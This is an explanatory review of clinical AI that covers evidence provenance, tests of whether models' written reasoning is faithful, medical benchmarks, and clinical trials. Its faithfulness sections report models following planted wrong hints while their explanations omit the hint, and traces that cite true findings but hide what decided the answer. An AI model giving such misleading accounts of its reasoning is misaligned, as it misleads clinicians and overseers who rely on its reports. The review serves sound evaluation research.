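Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, describe HEG-TKG, a system that compares easily confused nerve and muscle diseases using a database of facts from guidelines and PubMed articles. Only 37% of the claims in its answers carry a citation, but the paper puts its verifiability at 100% because the software stores all the evidence it gave the model for each question, which comes from 199 articles on average. This log would help someone investigating a mistake, but a neurologist who doubts an uncited claim would have to search all those articles for support that may not be there.

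One advantage of logs is that they don't depend on what the model writes about itself, because ordinary software produces them. Some regulations require them. Maps also come from outside the written trace, so a tester can compare the two. *S-Chain* (2025), for example, examines whether a model's written reasoning about a medical image uses the regions marked in the image.

The written trace most resembles a colleague explaining a decision, but users often don't see the full trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what vendors documented in May 2026. OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning, not the full text. Anthropic could return the full text, a model-written summary, or nothing, and nothing was the default for its Fable and Mythos models. A summary adds another step at which content can change. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down,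 so even the full text may omit part of the reasoning.

### A false premise that a reader can find

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman arrives at hospital confused, with a blood sodium of 122 mmol/L, well below the normal range. Her record lists amlodipine for blood pressure and sertraline, an antidepressant she started three weeks ago. A doctor asks an assistant for the likely cause and gets this trace:

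1. The sodium is 122 mmol/L, which is low enough to cause confusion.
2. She takes indapamide, a diuretic for high blood pressure.
3. Diuretics of this kind often cause low sodium in older women.
4. The diuretic is the likely cause, so stop it and repeat the blood test.

Every step is plausible and the conclusion follows, but indapamide appears nowhere in the record. The doctor can discover this in about a minute by checking the record for each stated fact about this patient, here the sodium level and the diuretic. She needs a medical source to check the general claim about diuretics. While reading the drug list, she would probably also notice the sertraline, which can lower sodium too and which the hospital might otherwise have continued.

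The trace is useful here even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If the assistant had written only "probably a drug effect", the doctor would have had no premise to look up.

### A sound trace that did not produce the answer

In another invented case, a man has a red, swollen, painful calf and a slight fever. His family doctor wrote "probably cellulitis" (a skin infection) in the referral. The assistant diagnoses cellulitis, citing the redness, pain, fever and a raised inflammation marker. All four findings are in the record and fit an infection.

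A tester then deletes the words "probably cellulitis" and asks again. The assistant answers deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, and cites the swelling, the pain and the same raised marker. Both traces look sound because the findings fit either diagnosis. The family doctor's guess decided the original answer but did not appear in the trace.

The hospital doctor could not have discovered this by checking the trace against the record, because every step in the trace was true. She believes two independent opinions favour an infection when there is only one, so she may not order the ultrasound scan that would show a clot.

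### How researchers test faithfulness

The trace for the swollen calf is unfaithful because it does not reflect what produced the answer. An answer can come from the written steps, from something in the question that the steps leave out, or from both. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, so an answer can be right even when its trace is unfaithful, or wrong when a faithful trace starts from a misread scan.

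Researchers use three main tests:

- They insert a hint, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the model follows it and whether the trace mentions it.
- They alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. If the answer depends on that step, it often should.
- They compare each step with the record, the image or the literature. This exposes false premises like the invented diuretic, but an unfaithful trace can pass.

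*Lie to Me* (2026) describes variations on these tests, such as cutting the reasoning trace short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. It also cites evidence that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. Results from general puzzles may therefore not apply to medicine, where there has been little testing. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field. It found no clinical study that had tested how a model's internal computations affect its answer, so the medical evidence comes mostly from changing a model's input and observing its output.

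### Models follow wrong hints and often don't mention them

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions. They added a line stating that a particular option was correct, and in one version of the test that option was wrong.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
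|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other two, but it mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, which would at least have warned readers.

The hint, "the correct answer is B", was very blunt. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may treat the hint as one, so a doctor's tentative guess in a referral might have a smaller effect. Not every irrelevant cue misled the models. When Afolabi and colleagues put the right answer in position B in all three worked examples, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the questions that followed.

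Some researchers also argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, in a reply cited by *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). This is reasonable, since a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. But in the calf case, the trace left out the one thing that decided the answer, which a doctor would want to know.

Other medical studies have found similar results. Afolabi and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, MedOmni-45°, which uses seven kinds of hint and scores models on whether they answer accurately, mention the hint and resist it. No model combined good performance with good safety. In a study of chest X-rays, Moll and colleagues added cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) reports that text cues in this study changed the explanations more than image cues did,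 and that accuracy was not associated with the quality of the explanation.

### Deleting or editing a step

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether individual steps affected the answer. They told each model to give up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied from the question. They then blacked out one of these phrases in the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that many steps were justifications added after the fact.

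Another explanation is that exam questions contain redundant clues. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and large bubbles inside his white blood cells, all of which point to the same inherited disease. A doctor who used all three clues would still give the same diagnosis if one were missing. The test therefore underestimates how much the steps matter, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound.

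They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, although accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The claim holds only for the rates within two groups of very different sizes, the answers that were originally wrong and those that were originally right. ChatGPT originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that deletions corrected about a third of its wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of its right ones, or roughly 3 answers corrected and 5 spoiled per 100 questions.

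Bhowal and Mahanta edited the trace itself, using two small medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma:

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes some reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and states the answer that the edited version implies.
3. The model receives the image and question again, this time with the edited reasoning, and gives a new answer.

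The score counts only cases in which the edit should change the answer:

$$\text{mediation score}=\frac{\text{answers that changed to the implied one}}{\text{cases in which the edit should change the answer}}$$

They supplied the edited reasoning in two ways. They either put it in the prompt under the label "Evidence" or inserted it where the model's own reasoning would normally be, so the model only had to continue with the answer.

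| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited reasoning labelled as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited reasoning inserted as the model's own | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Inserted, when the edit concerned whether a finding was present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Inserted, when the edit concerned left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most about 3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical detail. But LLaVA-Med looks mostly faithful or mostly unfaithful depending on which of two methods the testers used to give it the edited reasoning. A vendor who quotes a faithfulness score should say how the testers did this.

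Bhowal and Mahanta prefer inserting the text as the model's own, because the model then can't treat it as somebody else's claim. That seems right, but the test shows only that an answer follows whatever text is put in place of the model's reasoning, not that the original reasoning produced the original answer. The reasoning also averaged only 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, so these scores are weak evidence about a large model that writes several pages.

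The left-right result is based on only 29 and 38 cases, but it suggests that a radiologist who corrects "left" to "right" in a displayed trace shouldn't assume the conclusion will change too.

A model's reliance on its written reasoning can also do harm, because the model will often follow a false detail in that reasoning. When MedGemma received its own unedited reasoning as evidence, it answered 71.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly. With one detail of the reasoning changed, this fell to 47.6%, even though the model still had the correct image.

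### ClinHallu and the stage at which an error enters

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark designed to find out where such details come from. It has 7,031 questions about medical images, drawn from four existing collections, and divides the reasoning for each into three stages. In one example, the model has to identify the type of MRI scan. It should recognize that the fluid in the brain is bright (visual recognition), recall that fluid is bright on a T2-weighted scan and dark on a T1-weighted one (knowledge recall), and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted (reasoning integration).

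An AI judge compares each stage with a reference trace. If the model misread the image, its later stages would probably be wrong as well, so the researchers give it the reference version of the earlier stages before they judge a later one. They tested eleven models, including these:

| Model | Correct answers | Errors in seeing | Errors in knowledge | Errors in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
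| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |

Perception errors were the most common kind for all eleven models. MedGemma had a high rate of reasoning errors, partly because it failed to complete some of its reasoning traces.

Replacing a stage with a reference version also shows how much that stage affects the answer. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, a reference description of the image raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on average, while reference knowledge raised it by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, which has harder, expert-level questions, the description raised accuracy by 13.8 points and the knowledge by 33.4. A hospital that wants to improve a tool would need to know which kind of question its doctors ask.

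These gains may be too high because of how the reference traces were made. The AI model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote them, and the researchers kept those that another Qwen model judged complete and consistent with the right answer. A trace written to support the right answer may reveal that answer. It may also reach the right answer from a wrong description of the image, which is the problem that faithfulness tests look for. On MedXpertQA, supplying the reference description turned 22% of previously right answers into wrong ones, so some descriptions may well be faulty. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a 10% sample and agreed with the AI judge about 90% to 94% of the time. This supports the judge's labels, but the evaluators did not check the reference traces.

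*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. In Kim and colleagues' tests, however, step-by-step prompting lowered error rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning compounds an early misperception instead of correcting it, which would fit the importance of seeing the image correctly. A radiologist with little time should therefore compare the trace's description with the image before she considers the argument based on it.

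### Diagnostic systems that show evidence for each step

DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2026, suggests diagnoses for patients who may have a rare disease. A language model directs more than 40 tools, ranks the possible diseases and links its reasoning to sources. According to a summary by Ahmed and colleagues, ten specialists in rare diseases reviewed 180 cases, with three specialists for each case, and the average reference accuracy was 95.4%.

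The specialists judged whether each reference was reliable and relevant to the diagnosis, according to the news report *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*. They found that most sources were real and on the right subject, but some web addresses looked plausible and did not exist, and some references belonged to a wrong diagnosis. They could not confirm from this review that the cited evidence had determined the ranking. To find out, someone would have to remove a source or a test result and run the case again.

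A well-referenced diagnosis can also be wrong. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in about 57% of cases in its main reported result, so it probably produces well-referenced arguments for the wrong disease too. The BMJ journal blog post *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes the evidence-linked logic but says the clinical impact is still unproven.

In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) describe liteOdyssey, a system that keeps a fuller record of what it does. They wrote its diagnostic procedure as a plain-language document that clinicians can read and change. A language model follows the document and consults biomedical databases, and the system records each database query, the intermediate rankings and the final weighing of candidate diagnoses. The queries are the most dependable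 part of this record, because a reader can confirm that the system consulted a gene database and see what came back. The model's comments between queries are generated text and, like any other trace, may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

The record helped the developers find the rule at which the reasoning had gone wrong in failed cases, and clinicians decided which changes to accept. The finished system ranked the right disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases, compared with 26.5% for the model alone. The model alone had neither the procedure nor the databases, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

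The results were much weaker for 515 real patients whose diseases a standard work-up had failed to identify. The system put the right disease first for 20.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. For about four in five, a doctor would have received a detailed, inspectable record that led to the wrong first suggestion.

HEG-TKG covers only six diseases but links individual claims to articles. Three neurologists rated its answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability than those of the same model without the database. Ahmed and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts cited for them. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims. Most of the others were on the abstract's topic but were not stated in it. Ahmed and colleagues report 99% agreement because they count every claim that the abstract did not contradict.

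In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues injected a clinical error into each of 15 cases, and the system resisted the error in 12. They call this "parametric resistance", which suggests that the model fell back on knowledge from its training. That is good for the patient, but it also means the supplied evidence probably did not decide those answers. A system can therefore cite real, relevant sources and still base its answer on something else, such as its training.

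### Whether clinicians need explanations at all

Ahmed and colleagues argue that clinicians can't act on recommendations they can't verify. A tool that is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for the one a doctor is treating, and she can't tell from its average accuracy whether it is. She also needs to know the reason for a recommendation to disagree with it, and the patient needs to know it to contest the decision.

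The philosopher Alex John London rejected the demand that medical AI be explainable in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, while convincing theories have led them to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. In his view, careful testing of a tool's accuracy for its intended purpose matters more than an explanation of how it works.

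In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that explanations can mislead. They doubt that current methods can justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead. As Afolabi and colleagues summarise the problem, a method may highlight the features that influenced a prediction without showing what the model has learned about them. People may then believe the model reasons as they do, and trust it too much.

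Those who want explanations can reply to London that an assistant is not much like aspirin. A trial tests a fixed drug for a particular condition, but an assistant accepts any question, and its developer may replace the model every few months. No trial will cover most of the questions doctors ask. Those who agree with London can answer that this is a reason to restrict such tools to tested uses, and that an explanation can't replace the missing test when it may not reflect how the tool works.

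They can also reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that written reasoning is easier to check than the methods criticised in 2021. A doctor can establish that "she takes indapamide" is false, whereas a coloured patch on a scan contains no definite claim to check. But the hint experiments show that the 2021 objection still applies to text, because a model can write a convincing explanation that leaves out what decided its answer. Patients may be especially easy to convince. When Afolabi and colleagues asked ten laypeople and five physicians to rate three models' answers to 30 patient questions, the physicians found clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

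The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". There is a strong case for giving doctors evidence they can check, even if the reasoning shown isn't how the model reached its answer, because a false premise is a good reason to distrust the answer either way. The case for treating that reasoning as an account of how the model works is much weaker. Even if a doctor checks every step and finds no mistake, the answer may be wrong or may simply repeat a guess from the referral, so she also needs to know how often the tool has been right for patients like hers.

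## Finding out whether benchmark accuracy carries over to patient care

A doctor who asks how often an assistant has been right for patients like hers will usually get a benchmark score, but few of these scores come from actual care. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Most of the others used exam questions or invented patients.

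### What exam questions and rubrics measure

Each question in an exam-style benchmark such as MedQA describes a patient in a paragraph, and the model chooses the diagnosis or the next step from a list of possible answers. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), and later models have done better. A high score shows that a model has a lot of medical knowledge and can apply it once someone else has examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and included the right answer in the list.

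OpenAI's HealthBench does away with the list. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 realistic health conversations, with about 48,000 scoring criteria between them. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful, and

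$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{maximum points available}}$$

A hypothetical rubric for a parent's question about a feverish baby gives 10 points for saying that a baby under three months must see a doctor the same day, 5 for explaining how to take the temperature, and minus 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that gives the warning but also recommends aspirin earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%. An answer that only explains how to take the temperature earns 33%, although it omits the advice the parent most needed. The score mixes safety with completeness and helpfulness, in proportions that depend on the points assigned to each criterion.

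| Benchmark | Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 32.0 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 0.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5 (thinking) | 46.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 43.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
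| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |

The first four scores are from an OpenAI chart of models that are now old. The others are from 2026 and appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. HealthBench Professional covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access.

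The physicians' score of 43.7 is the share of rubric points they earned, not the share of replies they got right. A doctor who writes a short, correct reply loses points for what she leaves out. OpenAI designed the benchmark, and its own product came first on it. But the choice of questions probably worked against the models. About a third came from doctors who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations.

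A second comparison, reported in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), did not depend on rubric points alone. A separate panel of physicians compared answers written by models and by physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the version available to free users, above the physicians on accuracy, completeness and the other criteria, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This is evidence that a current chatbot can write a better reply to a written question than a doctor can. However, reviewers may well recognise a model's style, and it is unclear whether they also reward its answers for being longer and more polished.

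Among the models of late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 58, on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*. The index is a weighted average in which medical knowledge counts for 25% and avoiding hallucination for 10%. The rest covers general abilities, such as reasoning over long documents. Claude Opus 5.5 often guesses when it lacks a fact, so a hospital worried about invented content should look at the component scores rather than the total.

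### Familiar questions and helpful answer options

Exam questions circulate online for years, often with their answers, so a model's training data may include them. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data to check.

Benchmark designers usually guard against contamination by keeping some questions secret. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) released 30% of their benchmark's consultation cases and held back 70%. To see what contamination would look like, they built two systems that cheated. One received the public cases and their answers along with each question, and the other was trained further to memorise them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the real models showed this pattern, so memorising these cases doesn't explain their scores. Nobody can now run the same check on MedQA, because it has been public for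 years.

The answer options can also help a model score well. A model that has learned which diagnosis usually accompanies a set of symptoms may pick it from the list without working through the case. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". Unlike planted-error tests, which change the facts of a case, this test changed only the list of options. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions.

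| Model | Right with the original options | Right with "None of the other answers" | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should be unaffected, because the reasoning is the same in both versions. I would expect some fall even from a good doctor, however,

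 because choosing "none" means rejecting every remaining option, including any that is a reasonable second choice. The study had no human group to compare. It does show that part of the original score depended on seeing the right answer in the list, which no patient provides. The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, so the effect may be smaller still in the models of late 2026.

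### Averages, rare errors and repeated runs

A model's average score can improve while its worst answers stay bad. The best scores on HealthBench doubled within a year. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Even a tool with a very low error rate makes many errors when enough people use it. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The remaining 0.4% is about 28 responses. At 100,000 responses a day, the same rate would produce 400 unsafe or inaccurate ones. The rate alone doesn't show how serious the errors are, which could range from a wrong date to a fatal dose. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses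 with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. A buyer would need to know the starting rate, because that could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.03%.

Most benchmarks also count one attempt per question, although a model can answer the same question differently the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

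Much of that gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with each try, as it does with each sentence of a clinical note. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time, and a doctor who asks it 20 questions gets no wrong answers only 54% of the time.

The exam is a general test, so its rates don't transfer to medicine. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on it, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is a further reason for caution with models that read scans.

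### Scoring cases by the harm an answer could do

NOHARM was designed to measure dangerous advice directly. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in ten fields, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, the researchers asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad actions a doctor might take, then merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a harmful commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians put the action at the extreme end of the scale.

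In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with other drugs beforehand and a slower infusion. Both plans seem medically competent, and a score for melanoma knowledge would hardly distinguish them.

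Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4's clinical notes, where major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

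The split depends partly on how strict the grading is. The grading software often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up that a doctor might add without being told, though a missing urgent test is more serious. A hallucinated fact affects the NOHARM score only if it leads to a listed action, and the researchers did not check citations.

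The main score combines the two kinds of error. Precision *P* is the share of recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, recall *R* is the share of appropriate actions that the answer included, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Mild, moderate and severe items are weighted 1, 8 and 24. In an invented case with one severe, two moderate and four mild actions to recommend, the total weight is 44. A plan that includes everything except the severe item covers six of seven actions but only 20 of 44 points, so its weighted recall is 45%. With perfect precision, its F₁ is 63%. Its unweighted recall would be 86%, even though the omission could kill the patient.

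Software also did the grading here, and AI judges can be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, with an alpha of 0.042 where 1 is full agreement. NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.80, about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its agreement was probably higher because deciding whether an answer recommends a particular blood test is much easier than rating the answer's harm on a ten-point scale.

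Every model's advice got worse when the cases included realistic clutter. Physicians had chosen ten changes to each case, such as an additional past illness, that should not affect the advice. The clinical tools were less sensitive to these changes, and as a group they outperformed the best general models. In contrast, eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison by NYU Langone researchers in which general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, so neither supports a general rule about which type to buy. How people access a tool may also affect its performance. Wherever Wu and colleagues could compare the two methods, scores were lower when they typed the cases into products by hand than when they used the automated connection, though they ran the tests on different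 dates.

### When members of the public do the asking

All of these tests give the model the facts it needs, but a patient at home has to decide which facts to mention. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asking them what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a control group used any source they liked.

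| | Models given the scenario directly | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Some told the model too little, and others did not adopt a correct suggestion. Tests in which a second language model played the patient did not predict these problems. Naming the illness is also not enough, because even on their own the models chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time (second row).

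The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully or less calmly. The models tested are also old. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for missing context, the ability that would help most, but its evidence consists of ratings of responses, not data on what users did next. OpenAI also says that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, so repeating the experiment with current models would be very valuable.

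Some systems can gather information well. Normand and colleagues cite a study in which AMIE, a conversational system from Google, outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures in interviews with simulated patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) then tested such a system in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study can establish that the system can work in a clinic, but a larger, controlled trial is needed to find out whether patients do better.

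### Clinicians with and without AI

An early trial found no clear benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, even though they know which facts matter. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Normand and colleagues cite a later trial in which GPT-4 did help physicians with complex cases.

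Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial with a newer model. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. They wrote two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked, including AI, in varying order, so each physician's plans could be compared with their own. Plans were significantly better in both conditions that allowed AI.

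The gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the best models alone. Many hardly used the assistant. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left good suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own, which means the physicians contributed things the model had missed.

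That last result is less useful than it sounds. The researchers knew from the experts' ratings which suggestions were good, but a physician who adopts every suggestion will also adopt the bad ones. In these cases, there were apparently few enough bad suggestions for the total to rise. Trials that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice better test whether they can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

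The comparison between physicians and models is also biased toward the models. Language models supplied the initial list of actions, and the score rewards thorough plans, which models readily produce. A physician who assumes that the patient will come back next week may leave that out of the plan. Comparing the same physicians with and without AI is fairer, although part of the gain with AI could also come from fuller plans rather than better decisions.

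Asking one model to review another's advice also helped. A reviewer from a different developer improved the results by 2.6 percentage points more than a model reviewing its own work. This supports the idea that separate checkers share fewer mistakes. But the effect is small, and the final reviewer's strength mattered more.

### A trial in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Its earlier decision support used fixed decision trees in the patient record, which could not handle the variety of problems clinicians saw, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda then built AI Consult, a safety net based on GPT-4o that works inside the record and comments on the clinician's decisions. The developers designed it to intervene only at key points, because clinicians learn to ignore a tool that interrupts constantly.

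Normand and colleagues summarise the results. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, and clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than colleagues without it:

| Stage of the visit | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% |
| Ordering investigations | 10% |
| Making the diagnosis | 16% |
| Choosing the treatment | 13% |

These are relative reductions. If 20 of every 100 visits had included a diagnostic error, a 16% reduction would lower that to about 17. In a service with hundreds of thousands of visits, this would still spare thousands of patients an error. The researchers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm.

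This is the strongest result in AI's favour so far, because the patients were real and the clinicians were busy. The model tested was much weaker than those of late 2026. Patients' own reports of how they felt soon afterwards were only slightly better with the tool, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit such a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a study would need to be very large to detect a benefit to their health. Some of the reduction in history-taking errors may reflect better record-keeping, since a reviewer can judge only what the clinician wrote down. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, worked with Penda on the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

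AI Consult left clinicians in charge by commenting after they had seen the patient and made a decision. A tool that writes the first plan could have quite different effects, even if it uses the same model.

### A medication review on NHS records

Normand and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for unsafe prescribing in real patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The model's output did not affect anyone's care. The researchers selected 300 of 2.1 million adults to cover a range of risk and complexity, and excluded 23 because of poor data. An expert clinician then judged each problem the model reported and each action it proposed.

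| Of 206 patients with a real problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| The model noticed that something was wrong | 206 |
| It also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| It also proposed the right action | 71 |

The model got everything right for only 34% of the patients who had a problem, although a vendor could truthfully advertise 100% sensitivity. It also correctly found no problem in 59 of the 71 patients without one, so it was fully correct for 130 of all 277 patients (46.9%).

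Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors, such as the claim that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contained an opioid. In the other 153, the model applied correct knowledge badly. It advised a 56-year-old woman taking ramipril in 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets to stop one of them as a duplicate, but she needed both because no single tablet contains her intended dose of 3.75 mg. It also recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart all the heart drugs that had been discontinued nine months earlier. Each recommendation follows a guideline and might well be marked correct in an exam question about a younger patient.

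The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm. The model had only coded entries, without the doctors' free-text notes or a drug reference, so a system with both should avoid some of these mistakes.

The model was also inconsistent, so a pharmacist who ran the tool twice could get two different lists of problems for the same patient. When the researchers ran each record ten times, patients the model had flagged at first were flagged again 96.4% of the time, but those it had passed at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

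The 100% is also in doubt because the clinician saw the model's output before judging and may have been drawn towards agreeing with it. The researchers estimated that if she had judged independently, the model's inconsistency would have limited its agreement with her on whether a patient had a problem to about 87.8%, but the actual agreement was 95.7%. It would have been better to have several clinicians review the records first without seeing the output.

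The study helps answer a question left open by Kim and colleagues' comparison of general and medical models, because it tests the same model with and without extra medical training. With that training, the score rose from 0.196 out of 1 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.239 for its medical version, MedGemma, but a smaller general model from OpenAI scored 0.334. The scoring may favour OpenAI's models, because one of them, gpt-oss-120b, helped turn the clinician's comments into the reference answers.

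### Compared with what?

The 46.9% is low compared with a perfect review, but Normand and colleagues did not measure how often a pharmacist or a family doctor would get everything right for the same patients. They point out that the NHS lacks the staff to carry out all the medication reviews it wants, so for some patients the alternative to an imperfect review is no review.

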